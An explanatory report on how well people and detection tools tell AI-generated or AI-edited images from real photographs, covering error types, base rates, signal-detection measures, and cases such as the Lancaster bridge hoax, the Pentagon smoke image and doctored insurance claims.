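# Detecting AI-generated images and memes: how well people and tools do, and what their errors cost

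## What counts as an AI-generated image, and what counts as an error

An AI-generated image is a picture that a generative model has produced whole, usually from a written description. A generative model is a program trained on a very large number of existing pictures. These tools reached the general public in 2022. Since then, newsrooms have tried to tell AI-generated images from human-made photographs and drawings before publishing them, as have courts when a photograph arrives as evidence, social media companies when they attach labels, and ordinary users when a picture looks suspicious. Many of these pictures are memes, which are images, usually captioned, that people copy and alter as they share them to make a joke or a point. Every detection method makes mistakes, but some disputes about those mistakes are really about what the word "AI-generated" covers.

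Most recent text-to-image models are diffusion models or close relatives of them. In training, the developer adds random noise to captioned pictures and trains a neural network to predict that noise. After many millions of pictures, the network can clean up a noisy image so that it moves toward what a caption describes. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure randomness, as Chalkdust's *What a load of noise* explains for beginners, and refines it step by step, guided by the user's text. According to Shirvani's *Image Generation Models* (2026), developers moved this work from the pixels to a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder expands at the end. Many leading systems have since adopted flow matching, where the network learns a straighter path from noise to picture and needs fewer steps. Another family of models builds the picture piece by piece, predicting each piece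 from those before it, much as a chatbot predicts words. Outsiders often cannot tell which method a product uses. OpenAI declined to say for Images 2.0, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws* (2026).

### Where the line falls

The same models also alter pictures that people have made. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes users changing an image's setting, style or composition while keeping more of its details. An AI-edited image is a human-made photograph or drawing that a generative model has partly changed, by anything from lightly retouching it to altering its meaning. An ordinary edited photograph is one that somebody has cropped, brightened or retouched with non-generative software.

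These definitions are harder to apply in practice, because a great many photographs now pass through some AI tool, and whoever asks "is it AI?" has to decide how much of that counts. European Union law offers one answer. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, in force since 2 August 2026 according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), requires companies that provide generative systems to put machine-readable marks on the output. Guidelines that the European Commission (2026) issued two weeks earlier apply this duty to both new material and existing content that an AI system has altered, but exempt "standard editing" and minor changes. The exempt edits include sharpening, colour correction, small crops, red-eye removal and, perhaps surprisingly, colourising a black-and-white photograph. The exemption does not cover adding or removing a person in a way that changes the picture's meaning, swapping a face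 or altering somebody's skin colour. The EU has also designed separate label icons for fully AI-generated and partially modified content, as described in eWeek's *EU Sets Rules Roadmap for Deepfake, AI Content Labels*.

Researchers do not necessarily draw the line where the Commission's guidelines do. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested detection software on 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online and 638 genuine photographs of related subjects. It instructed the general-purpose AI models in the test to count generation, editing, recreation and enhancement as AI, and to leave out only ordinary cropping and compression. Under those instructions, a detector is right to flag a press photograph that someone has sharpened with an AI tool. Under the Commission's guidelines, the same photograph needs no mark, so flagging it would be a false alarm.

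Commercial tools also disagree about what counts as AI-generated. In *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) had AI chatbots enhance the lighting and blur the backgrounds of 15 press photographs, then submitted the results to five detection tools. The most lenient tools labelled four of the images (27%) as AI-generated, and the strictest labelled 14 (93%). A co-founder of ScamAI, the strictest, said that its model treats any AI filter as manipulation. The founder of Sightengine, one of the lenient ones, said that its basic model looks for images that are wholly generated or heavily edited. Both positions are defensible, but the tools do not state them alongside the verdict, so a user who reads "AI-generated" cannot tell which meaning applies.

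Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, propose treating an image as synthetic for a given purpose only when a generative step has materially changed the property that matters for that purpose. A case from Yu and colleagues shows why this is useful. Someone edited two parked vehicles out of a photograph and submitted it as proof that a fire hazard had been cleared. Most of the scene was untouched, so the photograph could still be used to identify the building, but it was false evidence that the hazard was gone. A genuine photograph with the wrong date can also support a false story without containing any AI-generated content, so even a perfect AI detector could not establish whether the story told with an image is true.

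Partial edits are also harder to catch than wholly generated images. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) tested a freely available detector on wholly generated images, with a set of 200 images, and on AI-edited photographs, with 100 pairs of originals and edits. The detector did better on the wholly generated images. Any accuracy figure therefore depends on how many edited pictures the testers included.

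### Four ways of telling

The oldest method is for a person to study the picture for oddities and perhaps check where it came from. A trained detector is software that has learned from examples to score how likely an image is to be AI-generated. A watermark is an invisible signal that a generator adds to the pixels of its images and that a matching tool can read. Content credentials are signed records of an image's origin and edits, stored in its file under a standard called C2PA. Some of the "AI" labels on social media are based on them.

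People judging by eye and trained detectors can assess any picture, but both can mistake real images for AI-generated ones and AI-generated images for real ones. Watermarks and content credentials depend on the cooperation of whoever made the image. Google, OpenAI, Meta and TikTok have opened checking tools to the public, but these mainly recognise content from their own makers' products, according to a European Broadcasting Union guide for journalists (EBU, 2026). Editing or compression can also weaken the signal these tools look for. Finding a watermark is strong evidence that an image is AI-generated, but if none is found, the image may still be AI-generated.

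### Two errors and a threshold

A false positive is a human-made image judged to be AI-generated. A false negative is an AI-generated image judged to be human-made. The two errors can harm different people. In a courtroom, a false positive can discredit real evidence and a false negative can let fake evidence in, as *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) notes. The paper tested lay people on the kinds of images that turn up in legal disputes. Participants wrongly rejected 51.3% of the real receipts and missed 29.1% of the synthetic ones. The pattern reversed for pictures of damaged electronics, where they rejected 31.2% of the real ones and missed 43.1% of the fakes. A single accuracy figure would have hidden this difference.

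Trained detectors give each image a score, often between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which an image is called AI-generated. Raising the threshold reduces the number of human-made images wrongly flagged but increases the number of AI-generated ones missed. Many testers use 0.5, which isn't a neutral choice because it can produce very different error rates in different detectors. *REALIS* (2026), a study of detector performance on a curated set of images, applied that threshold to a range of detectors. Three of them flagged under 1% of the real images, while another flagged between 52% and 59%, depending on the set of photographs.

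The chance that a flagged image is fake depends on both the detector and how common fakes are among the images it checks, so a score of 0.98 can't be read as a 98% chance that the image is fake. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) explains the same problem in software for detecting AI-written text.

### Base rates

The base rate is the share of AI-generated images among all the images being checked. Suppose a platform checks 1,000,000 images, of which 5% are AI-generated, with a detector that is right 95% of the time on both AI-generated and human-made images. The detector correctly flags 95% of the 50,000 AI-generated images, or 47,500. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 950,000 human-made images, which is another 47,500. Half of the 95,000 flags are therefore wrong.

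If half the images are AI-generated, the same detector flags 475,000 of the 500,000 AI-generated images and 25,000 of the 500,000 human-made ones. Of its 500,000 flags, 95% are correct.

Jia and colleagues give the general formula. With a base rate π, a true-positive rate TPR (the share of AI-generated images that the detector flags) and a false-positive rate FPR (the share of human-made images that it flags), the share of flags that are right is

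π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

In the example, half the flags are wrong because the base rate and the error rate are both 5%. When the base rate falls below the error rate, most flags are wrong. At a base rate of 1%, the same detector's flags are right about 16% of the time. A much lower false-positive rate helps, but many flags can still be wrong. Jia and colleagues describe a detector that catches 90% of synthetic items and wrongly flags only 1% of real ones. At a 1% base rate, about 48% of its flags are right.

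The tool is right far more often about the images it doesn't flag. In the 5% case, it leaves 905,000 images unflagged, of which 2,500 are AI-generated, so it is right about 99.7% of them. Much of that accuracy comes from the rarity of AI-generated images, since a rule of never flagging anything would already be right 95% of the time.

Real base rates are hard to measure because measuring them requires a detector. *Synthetic Politics* (2025) estimated that 12.33% of images in posts on X about the 2024 US presidential election were AI-generated. The study used GPT-4o, a general OpenAI model, to classify the images, according to *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026). If GPT-4o had erred as often as the detector in the example, 5% in each direction, a measured 12.33% would correspond to a true share of only about 8%, because some of the images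 counted as AI-generated would be real. The 5% rate is illustrative, not a measurement of GPT-4o's errors, but the calculation shows how false positives inflate such estimates when AI-generated images are a minority.

The same tool can work well for one user and badly for another. A fact-checker examining pictures that are already suspect works at a high base rate, while a platform that scans every upload works at a low one. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compared a detector that combined several others with a single detector at a base rate of 1%. About 13% of the combined detector's flags would have been correct, compared with 57% of the single detector's, because the combined detector's false-positive rate was 9.4 times as high. The study recommends that users set the threshold according to their own base rate.

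### Sensitivity and response bias

Somebody who answers "AI" to every picture will catch every fake. To keep that from passing for skill, researchers borrow two measures from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology concerned with judgments under uncertainty. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", measures how well a judge separates two kinds of image, whatever the judge's leaning towards one answer. Response bias is the leaning itself. Both come from the hit rate, which is the share of AI-generated images the judge calls AI, and the false-alarm rate, the share of real images the judge calls AI:

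d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.95) is about 1.645 and z(0.05) is about −1.645. The detector in the worked example has a hit rate of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, so its d′ is about 3.29.

A person who calls every image AI-generated has a hit rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 100%. Because the two rates are equal, d′ is zero, the same as for someone tossing a coin. The calculation needs a correction because z(1) is infinite. Researchers add a half to each count and one to each total, as *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) does in a study of people trying to spot AI teammates. With 100 fakes and 100 real pictures, both rates become 100.5/101, or about 0.995, and both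 z values are about 2.58, so the difference is still zero.

The usual measure of response bias is the criterion c, which is minus half the sum of the same two z values. An unbiased judge scores zero. A negative c means a leaning towards answering "AI", and a positive c means a leaning towards "real" (*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, 2026). The person who calls everything AI has a c of about −2.58.

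Some real judges come close to giving the same answer every time. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, tested 19 AI models that can read images on the face portraits that 1,667 adults had judged in an earlier study. One model, claude-opus-4.8, answered "AI" 86.9% of the time. It correctly identified 96.2% of the AI-generated portraits but only 31.8% of the real photographs. Another, llama-4-maverick, correctly identified 98.5% of the real photographs but only 9.1% of the portraits made by ChatGPT. The adults were almost equally accurate on real photographs (85.7%) and AI-generated portraits (84.7%). Their c stayed near zero at every age, even though their d′ fell with age.

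Young adults had an average d′ of about 2.3. Two models released in July 2026 scored higher, claude-fable-5 at 3.41 and gpt-5.6-sol at 3.13. Their scores are close, but they make different errors. The first caught every AI-generated portrait but called 22.7% of the real photographs AI. The second caught about 87% of the AI-generated portraits and wrongly flagged one of the 66 real photographs, or about 1.5%. These rates may well not hold outside a tidy set of portraits. If they did hold for the million images with a base rate of 5%, claude-fable-5 would flag all 50,000 fakes along with some 216,000 human-made images, so about 19% of its flags would be right. About 75% of gpt-5.6-sol's flags would be right, but it would miss some 6,400 fakes.

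## The Lancaster bridge picture: when a fake cannot be ruled out in time

How many false alarms are worth accepting depends on the consequences of each kind of error, and can also depend on how long it takes to establish the truth. Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway tracks and bridges, had to weigh both in the early hours of 4 December 2025, when it learned of a picture that appeared to show a bridge in ruins.

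### An hour and a half in Lancaster

A 3.3-magnitude earthquake struck near Silverdale, on the Lancashire coast, at 23:23 on 3 December, according to British Geological Survey data in the Jersey Evening Post's *Did the earth move for you? residents ask in village* (2025). Houses shuddered, and some residents feared for the nuclear power station at nearby Heysham. A picture then circulated on social media showing Carlisle Bridge, a 179-year-old railway bridge in Lancaster, partly collapsed, with rubble on the ground and a large hole in the foreground.

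Network Rail learned of the picture at 00:30 (Abo Marq, *U.K. Rail Disruptions After AI-Generated Image of Bridge Collapse Circulates*, 2025). It immediately stopped all trains over the bridge and sent engineers to inspect it. The line fully reopened at about 02:00. The stoppage delayed 32 passenger and freight services, some as far away as Scotland (1News, *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge*, 2025).

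A BBC reporter also went to the bridge and found it undamaged, and the BBC published a photograph of the intact bridge next to the fake. The BBC had also run the fake through a chatbot, which identified signs of AI, but this was much weaker evidence than the visit. Full Fact's *Grok and Google Lens AI overviews claim fake imagery shows Huntingdon train* (2025) documented a case from a month earlier in which the chatbot Grok's output to users was that a fake picture of a stabbing victim on a train "appears to be a genuine photo".

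Nobody has publicly established who made the bridge picture, and the British Transport Police said they were not investigating. The law firm CMS's *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025) describes it as a digitally altered image of unverified origin that people suspect came from AI. If so, it was probably an existing photograph edited with AI rather than a wholly generated image, because it shows a recognisable place. PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Photo of Damaged Bridge Temporarily Halts Rail Services* (2025) points out that a user can get such an image in seconds by uploading a photograph and typing an instruction to make the bridge look as if it is falling down.

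The picture contained clues. Naomi Owusu, who runs the live-publishing platform Tickaroo, noticed unnaturally intense light, a nearby house in the wrong position and a missing metal fence. But a controller would have needed to know the spot well to catch the house and the fence, and Owusu accepted that no single detail proved the picture was fake. Such clues are also easier to find once everyone knows the answer.

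### Was stopping the trains a mistake?

Some have argued that the hoax did little harm. Tony Miles, a railway expert, told the BBC that the line carries mainly freight and sleeper trains at that hour. Sleepers run slowly to avoid waking passengers and can make up lost time. Wilkins, in *Officials Halt Dozens of Trains Due to AI Hoax*, also judged the social impact minimal. But Miles added that a delay could make somebody miss a medical appointment or a funeral, and Network Rail complained of the cost to taxpayers and the extra work for its staff.

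Wilkins also wrote that officials took the picture at face value. But the rail minister, Lord Hendy, said in a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025) that Network Rail had treated it like any unconfirmed report, such as a phone call from a member of the public. He said Network Rail stopped trains and sent people to look while other staff checked the report by other means. A controller can have good reason to stop trains without believing the picture.

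To see why, let p be the chance that the bridge is really damaged. Let C be the cost of a needless stop and L the loss from running trains over a broken bridge. A controller who stops the trains pays C for nothing if the bridge is sound, which has a chance of 1 − p. A controller who keeps them running suffers L if the bridge is broken, which has a chance of p. Stopping is the cheaper choice, on average, when

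(1 − p) × C < p × L,

which is the same as

p > C / (C + L).

Network Rail has not published either figure for this bridge, so this example uses illustrative values of £10,000 for C and £10 million for L. The limit is then £10,000 / £10,010,000, or about 0.1%. The controller should stop the trains if the chance that the damage is real is above about one in a thousand.

Suppose the controller starts from even odds, and the detector from the earlier base-rate example, which errs 5% of the time in each direction, labels the picture "AI". The label then has a 95% chance of being right, so the chance of real damage is still 5%, fifty times the limit. The expected loss is £500,000 from keeping the trains running and £9,500 from stopping them. On these figures, only an inspection could settle the matter.

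Miles's point about the quiet hour strengthens the case for stopping the trains, because a cheaper stop lowers the limit. After the detector's verdict, running the trains would be the better choice only if a needless stop cost more than about £526,000.

The assumption of even odds is easier to challenge. Wiberg notes in *Recent Earthquake Activity in Silverdale* that earthquakes of this size generally do no damage in the UK, and a stranger's picture on social media may not deserve even odds. If the controller put the chance of real damage at 1% before using the detector, an "AI" label would lower it to about 0.05%, and the trains could keep running. If the starting chance were above about 1.9%, the trains should stop whatever this detector shows.

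A controller who relied on the lower figure would also be assuming that the detector's error rate holds for partly edited photographs, which are harder to catch. If the detector caught only half of the edited fakes while still wrongly flagging 5% of genuine photographs, its "AI" label would be weaker evidence, and a starting chance of 1% would fall only to about 0.1%, at the limit. The detector might also wrongly flag more than 5% of genuine photographs if phones had automatically sharpened pictures taken in the dark, and nobody at Network Rail could have worked out such rates at half past midnight.

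Hoaxers could also change the calculation. If they sent 1,000 fake pictures for every genuine photograph of damage, the chance that any one picture was real would be about one in a thousand, and stopping trains for each one would no longer be clearly worthwhile. The remedy is to make checks faster. Lord Hendy listed drivers' reports, CCTV, structural monitoring systems and digital analytics as tools that Network Rail uses alongside an inspection. A camera trained on the bridge could cut a stop from ninety minutes to a few, which would lower C and make it easier to justify stopping trains as a precaution.

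Owusu wanted a clear process for checking such pictures before anyone acts on them. That may be right for a busy road or a shopping centre. But trains would keep crossing a railway bridge during the check, so it is better to stop them first and then check immediately.

### The Pentagon picture

Oxley, in *How AI hoaxes could move markets*, took the Lancaster case as a warning about what a better-aimed hoax could do. A picture had already unsettled a market two and a half years before the Lancaster case. On the morning of Monday 22 May 2023, a Facebook user posted an image of black smoke beside an official-looking building and said it was near the Pentagon. The image spread on Twitter through the Russian state network RT, the financial site ZeroHedge and a paid account called Bloomberg Feed, which had no connection with Bloomberg News.

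The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell about 0.3% just after 10 a.m. and quickly recovered, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023). Other accounts differ somewhat on the size. The Independent's *Fake AI image of Pentagon exploding goes viral on Twitter* gives a fall of 0.26% by 10:10, four minutes after one widely followed account had shared the claim. Anadolu Agency's *Fake image of Pentagon blast sparks US stock market panic* (2023) gives 0.15% and reports that the index was positive again at 10:11. AFP's *Fake image of a Pentagon explosion briefly goes viral* (2023) describes a ten-minute dip.

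Share prices can move by 0.3% for no visible reason, so the case for blaming the picture rests largely on timing. Marcelo (2023), in the Associated Press report *Fake Image of Pentagon Explosion Briefly Sends Jitters Through Stock Market*, noted that gold and US Treasury bonds, which investors buy when they are frightened, also rose briefly, which gives the case some further support. Marcelo also quoted Adam Kobeissi, who edits a markets newsletter, on a likely mechanism, which is that trading programs turn headlines into trades within milliseconds.

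If the index had recovered by 10:11, it did so before the official denial. The Arlington County Fire Department tweeted just before 10:30 that there had been no explosion, according to Kertscher at the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Doubts had already spread on Twitter. Nick Waters of the investigative group Bellingcat pointed out that a fence melted into the crowd barriers and that there were no other pictures, videos or witnesses. An explosion next to the Pentagon on a weekday morning would have had many witnesses, so their absence was evidence that the image was fake. In Lancaster, after midnight, a controller could have concluded very little from a lack of witnesses.

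Most of the cost was a transfer between investors. People who sold during those minutes lost a little to the people who bought from them, and those who didn't trade lost nothing. Under the cost rule, a trader's limit is much higher than a railway controller's. If selling needlessly costs 0.3% and holding shares through a real attack would cost a further 3%, the trader should sell only when the chance of a real attack is above about 9%. A program that sells on every alarming headline ignores that limit, although it may still profit if it sells before others do.

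### Doctored photographs in insurance and refund claims

When insurers believe fakes, they lose smaller sums, one claim at a time. The British insurer Admiral lists a designer watch that a customer made to look damaged with an AI filter, and a damaged car that appeared in two claims with different number plates. Admiral calls many of the altered images it sees "amateurish", and some were made with ordinary photo software. *UK brokers are not prepared for an AI fraud crisis*, in Insurance Business, describes a case in which someone used AI to add a crack to a picture of a van from a firm's social media page, then claimed £1,000.

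The large totals quoted in such stories cover every kind of fraud. British insurers detected £1.34 billion of bogus claims in 2025, according to Association of British Insurers figures reported in *Insurance fraud hits £1.34bn as criminals pursue higher-value claims* (Hughes, 2026). That is about 16% more than the £1.16 billion the association gives for 2024 in *Fraudulent insurance claims continue to top £1 billion*. Autotrade's *AI being used for fraudulent vehicle insurance claims* reports that Admiral's detected fraud rose by 71% to £86.8 million, but Admiral links the rise to people exaggerating their claims, with or without AI.

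Aviva (2026) identified more than 18,400 suspect claims worth £233 million in 2025, an average of about £12,700 each. The insurer says that a growing number of claims rely on AI-generated images and manipulated documents, particularly in motor insurance, but it does not say how many. These totals also exclude fakes that went undetected. A rise in detected fraud can mean more fraud, better detection or both. Aviva's total includes the Direct Line brands for the first time, so it is not directly comparable with earlier totals.

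Firms that sell detection report more dramatic numbers. Verisk, which sells image forensics to insurers, surveyed 1,000 US consumers and 300 claims professionals. Its *AI Editing Tools Are Fueling a New Era of Insurance Fraud* (2026) reports that one in three consumers would consider digitally altering an image or document to strengthen a claim. Its brochure, *The Democratization of Fraud* (2026), adds that 99% of the insurers surveyed had encountered manipulated documents, and that 57% did not feel very confident of detecting them at scale. What people say they would consider in a survey is a poor guide to what they do, and any insurer that has ever encountered one doctored document counts towards the 99%. The survey does not show what share of claims contain AI images.

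Evidence on refunds and damage claims outside insurance is even thinner. *The new face of insurance fraud*, from SAS, another software company that sells fraud-detection products, describes an Airbnb guest who faced a bill of over £12,000 because someone seeking compensation used altered photographs.

Insurers can also mistake real footage for a fake. *Woodgate & Clark’s Durkin worries as genuine claim footage is being chalked off* (O’Hanlon, 2026) reports that Sarah Durkin, director of investigation at the claims firm Woodgate & Clark, is concerned that people are dismissing real footage as AI. The customer bears the loss from that mistake, and it may be large, because Aviva rejects an entire claim once it finds fraud in part of it.

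Under the cost rule, if wrongly refusing a claim does about as much harm as wrongly paying one, the insurer should refuse only when the claim is more likely false than true. A claim that a detector has flagged may still be more likely to be honest, since most claims are. But an insurer that considers only its own losses will refuse on much weaker suspicion, because most of the harm from a wrong refusal falls on someone else.

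Unlike Network Rail, an insurer usually has time to investigate before it decides. Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, suggests asking for photographs from several angles, the original image files or a live video, and visiting the site where necessary. An honest customer with a damaged car can usually supply another photograph the same day.

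## Fifty thousand people judge photographs: how well the untrained eye does

Most people who come across a suspicious picture online have only the picture to judge by, and they rarely look at it for more than a few seconds. They can't send engineers to look at the bridge, as Network Rail could, or ask for another photograph, as an insurer can. The largest test of how well people judge pictures with no other evidence ran on a public Northwestern University website between February and August 2024.

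### The Northwestern experiment

*Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) reports 749,828 judgments from 50,444 website visitors, who saw one picture at a time and answered "real" or "AI-generated". Most of the findings come from the main phase, which had 37,568 visitors and 599 pictures of people. Of these pictures, 149 were real photographs whose origin the team had checked. For the other 450, the team made more than 3,000 images of similar scenes with Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion, and kept those that did not look fake at first glance. After a visitor's first five pictures, the site randomly limited the viewing time for each new one to 1, 5, 10 or 20 seconds, or set no limit.

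Visitors correctly identified 76% of the AI-generated images and 74% of the real photographs. That is a hit rate of 0.76 and a false-alarm rate of 0.26, which gives a d′ of about 1.35 (0.71 + 0.64). The young adults in the portrait test by Kim and colleagues averaged a d′ of about 2.3.

The averages leave out the easiest pictures. To focus on doubtful cases, the team dropped every image that more than 90% of visitors had judged correctly, 68 of them AI-generated and 4 real. Including them would probably raise the average for AI-generated images by two or three percentage points and hardly change the average for real photographs. Before the exclusion, accuracy on single images ranged from 32% to 99% for AI-generated images and from 28% to 92% for real ones. The upper limit is lower for real photographs because they rarely contain proof that they are real, while an AI-generated image can contain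 proof that it is fake, such as a sixth finger.

Visitors called 63% of the first pictures fake, and that share fell after a few more. The mix of pictures may partly explain the high initial share. Until May 2024 the site did not balance real and AI-generated pictures, and three quarters of the 599 were AI-generated. Someone with the study's average accuracy who saw pictures in that proportion would answer "fake" about 64% of the time. But the mix cannot easily explain why the share fell so quickly, so visitors were probably somewhat suspicious at first.

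Close-up portraits were the hardest scenes. Visitors caught 72.7% of the AI-generated portraits, compared with 77.2% of the full-length figures and 76.2% of the posed groups. A portrait usually has a blurred background and few objects, so there are fewer places for errors to appear. Candid groups didn't fit this pattern, since they were the busiest scenes and visitors caught only 73.4% of them. The exclusion rule may have narrowed the differences, because the team found it hardest to avoid obvious flaws in pictures other than portraits. Portraits were also the hardest real photographs. Visitors identified 71.1% of them correctly, perhaps because photographers retouch so many portraits.

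Viewers judged both real and AI-generated images with 72% accuracy after one second and 77% after five. With more time, accuracy improved only on the AI-generated images, to 80% at ten seconds and 82% at twenty. The share of AI-generated images that fooled most of their viewers fell from 43% at one second to 17% at twenty.

In a second phase, the team tested how much its selection of images had affected the results. It took the prompts behind 39 of its images, generated at least 11 new images from each and kept them all. The originals were harder to spot than 84% of the 482 new images. The effect was largest for originals that only 30% to 50% of visitors had identified as AI-generated. Accuracy on the unselected versions of those images was 31 percentage points higher.

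The 76% figure therefore applies to carefully chosen fakes. It is a reasonable guide to how well people would spot a hoaxer's work, since a hoaxer needs only one good picture, but it understates how easily they could spot the ordinary output of the same tools. Choosing a good fake takes little effort, though. For 21 of the 39 prompts, the best of the dozen or so new images was at least as deceptive as the one the researchers had picked.

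### Which flaws still help

Kamali and colleagues sorted the visible flaws into five groups. Anatomical flaws are mistakes in bodies, such as extra fingers or an impossibly long neck. Stylistic flaws affect the look of the picture, such as waxy skin or film-poster lighting in an ordinary scene. Functional flaws include objects that could not work, such as a guitar with slack strings or a backpack strap that merges into a jacket, as well as garbled lettering. Violations of physics include shadows that point in different directions and a mirror image that does not match the person in front of it. Sociocultural flaws are scenes that a society's customs make unlikely, such as swimsuits at a funeral.

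Visitors left 34,675 comments explaining their suspicions, of which 61% mentioned anatomy and 21% mentioned function. Among the 218 images that fewer than 80% of visitors judged correctly, researchers found functional flaws in 59% and anatomical flaws in 51%. The two sets of figures cover different pictures, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people overlooked functional flaws in objects. Extra viewing time also helped more with these flaws. Between one second and unlimited time, accuracy improved by 18% on images with functional flaws and by 11% on images with anatomical or stylistic flaws.

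The generators in this experiment date from 2024 or earlier, and some of the clues have since become much less useful. An expert quoted in CBS News' *Can you spot an AI image?* (2026) said that distorted fingers and unnatural eyes had largely disappeared. Garbled lettering is also becoming less common. Högemann, Betke and Thomas (2025), in *What you see is not what you get anymore*, write that the image model in OpenAI's GPT-4o produces coherent text and correct shadows and reflections. The glossy look is fading too, and Furze (2026), in *Can You Spot an AI Generated Image?*, writes that Google's Nano Banana models have moved away from it.

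Style still helped people detect AI-generated images in mid-2025, however. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports a test of people on portraits that Kim and colleagues later gave to AI models. Among people who took the test on a phone, those who said they relied on texture scored 4 points higher than others, after adjusting for age, sex and the other clues they used. Those who said they relied on a painting-like appearance scored 2.4 points higher. In the smaller group who used computers, no single clue was reliably linked to higher scores.

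Style is also the clue most likely to make people mistake a real photograph for an AI-generated one. Microsoft's quiz, described below, used more than 1,000 pictures, and only three had a success rate under 20%. All three were real photographs from the US national archives. Only 12.6% of players correctly judged the lowest-scoring one, which showed American troops in Afghanistan in unusual light, with a helicopter's blades frozen by a fast shutter.

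Functional and sociocultural clues may last longer, although none of these studies sorted images from 2026 generators by type of flaw. A generator that draws convincing fences can still leave out the one beside a particular bridge, as may have happened in the Lancaster picture.

### Later tests

People had trouble recognising AI-generated faces even before the current tools existed. In 2022 Nightingale and Farid asked 315 people to tell real faces from artificial ones. They were right 48.2% of the time, according to Högemann and colleagues, and a second group reached 59% after training. The artificial faces came from a generative adversarial network, or GAN, an older kind of model in which one neural network makes pictures and another tries to tell them from real ones. GANs can make very convincing pictures of the subject they were trained on, but not of other subjects. Diffusion models could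 draw almost anything, but their early pictures had conspicuous mistakes that made them easier to spot. Human accuracy has declined since then.

In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft's AI for Good Lab analysed about 287,000 judgments by some 12,500 people who played an online quiz in the first week of August 2024. Each game showed 15 pictures, drawn at random from about 350 real photographs and 700 images from several generators. The team chose a mix of easy and hard fakes. Players were right 62% of the time overall and 63% on AI-generated images, which implies roughly 60% on real photographs.

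Participants did best on images of people and worst on landscapes, both natural and urban. They caught fewer than half of the images in only two categories: GAN faces and real photographs in which the team had replaced one object with an AI-generated one. The older GAN technique was therefore harder to detect in this quiz than the newer ones. This report classes the altered photographs as AI-edited images, and most of their pixels were genuine.

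Högemann and colleagues used only pictures without people. In April 2025 they showed 104 German-speaking adults 25 real photographs of landscapes, buildings and interiors, along with five images from each of five generators. Overall accuracy was 63.7%. Participants recognised 87% of the Kolors images as AI-generated, but only 29% of the FLUX.1-dev images. Comments on the FLUX.1-dev images tended to describe a vague unease or lines that looked "too perfect", whereas images from the other generators were still recognisable by wrong reflections and crooked buildings. With only five images per generator, a single convincing picture could shift these figures considerably.

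People did much worse on a test designed to be hard. For *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) took real photographs of men and women from a public collection and used their captions as prompts for Midjourney's version 7. He ran each prompt several times and kept the most realistic results. In 233 sessions of 20 pictures each, 165 people were right 53.8% of the time. They correctly identified 55.8% of the real photographs and 51.8% of the AI-generated images. They took an average of 7.3 seconds per picture, and those who took more than about ten seconds did noticeably better than chance.

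In a survey by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, US adults recognised images from early Midjourney models as AI-generated about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time (Das, *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*). Both percentages cover only AI-generated images, so they don't measure how often the same people mistook real photographs for AI-generated ones.

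The title describes 54% as "close to chance", which is right if people also called about half of the real photographs AI, but that number is missing. If they called 46% of the real ones AI, their d′ was about 0.2. If they called only 10% AI, it was about 1.4, slightly better than at Northwestern, and the 54% would reflect caution about answering "AI" more than an inability to tell the images apart.

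The fall from 71% to 54% is more informative than either figure alone. If the same people judged old and new images mixed together with the same real photographs, the same false-alarm rate applies to both figures and cancels out when one d′ is subtracted from the other. The loss in d′ is then z(0.71) − z(0.54), or about 0.45.

Repeated surveys by the market-research firm Conjointly found similar results. In *Can consumers spot AI and real photos in 2024?* (2024), respondents recognised 51% of real photographs and 48% of AI-generated images, both lower than in June 2023. Image generators have improved in the meantime. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares four images made from the same prompt, which show a person explaining a diagram of cell division to a meeting. Their realism rises sharply from DALL-E 2 in March 2022 to Nano Banana Pro in November 2025.

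Kim and Kim's result does not fit a simple decline. Between August 2025 and January 2026, 1,664 adults (1,667 in the later paper's count) averaged 85.2% on portraits from two generators current in July 2025. They caught more of the portraits by Google's Imagen 3 than by ChatGPT (88% against 80% among phone users). For each real portrait, the researchers had each generator write a prompt to recreate it and then produce an image from that prompt. Participants first practiced on four pictures and were given the right answers.

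### Why the percentages do not line up

The test results differ so much that they could support almost any conclusion about how well untrained people do. The last column gives d′, calculated from the two percentages before it.

| Test | Pictures | AI-generated images recognised | Real photographs recognised | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kamali and colleagues, 2024 | People, hand-picked fakes | 76% | 74% | 1.35 |
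| Roca and colleagues, August 2024 | Mixed subjects, easy and hard | 63% | about 60% | 0.6 |
| Högemann and colleagues, April 2025 | Landscapes, buildings, interiors | 68% | 59% | 0.7 |
| Kim and Kim, 2025–26 | Portraits | 85% | 86% | 2.1 |
| Pavão, 2025 | People, hardest fakes only | 52% | 56% | 0.2 |
| Das, models since 2025 | Several generations of tools | 54% | not given | unknown |

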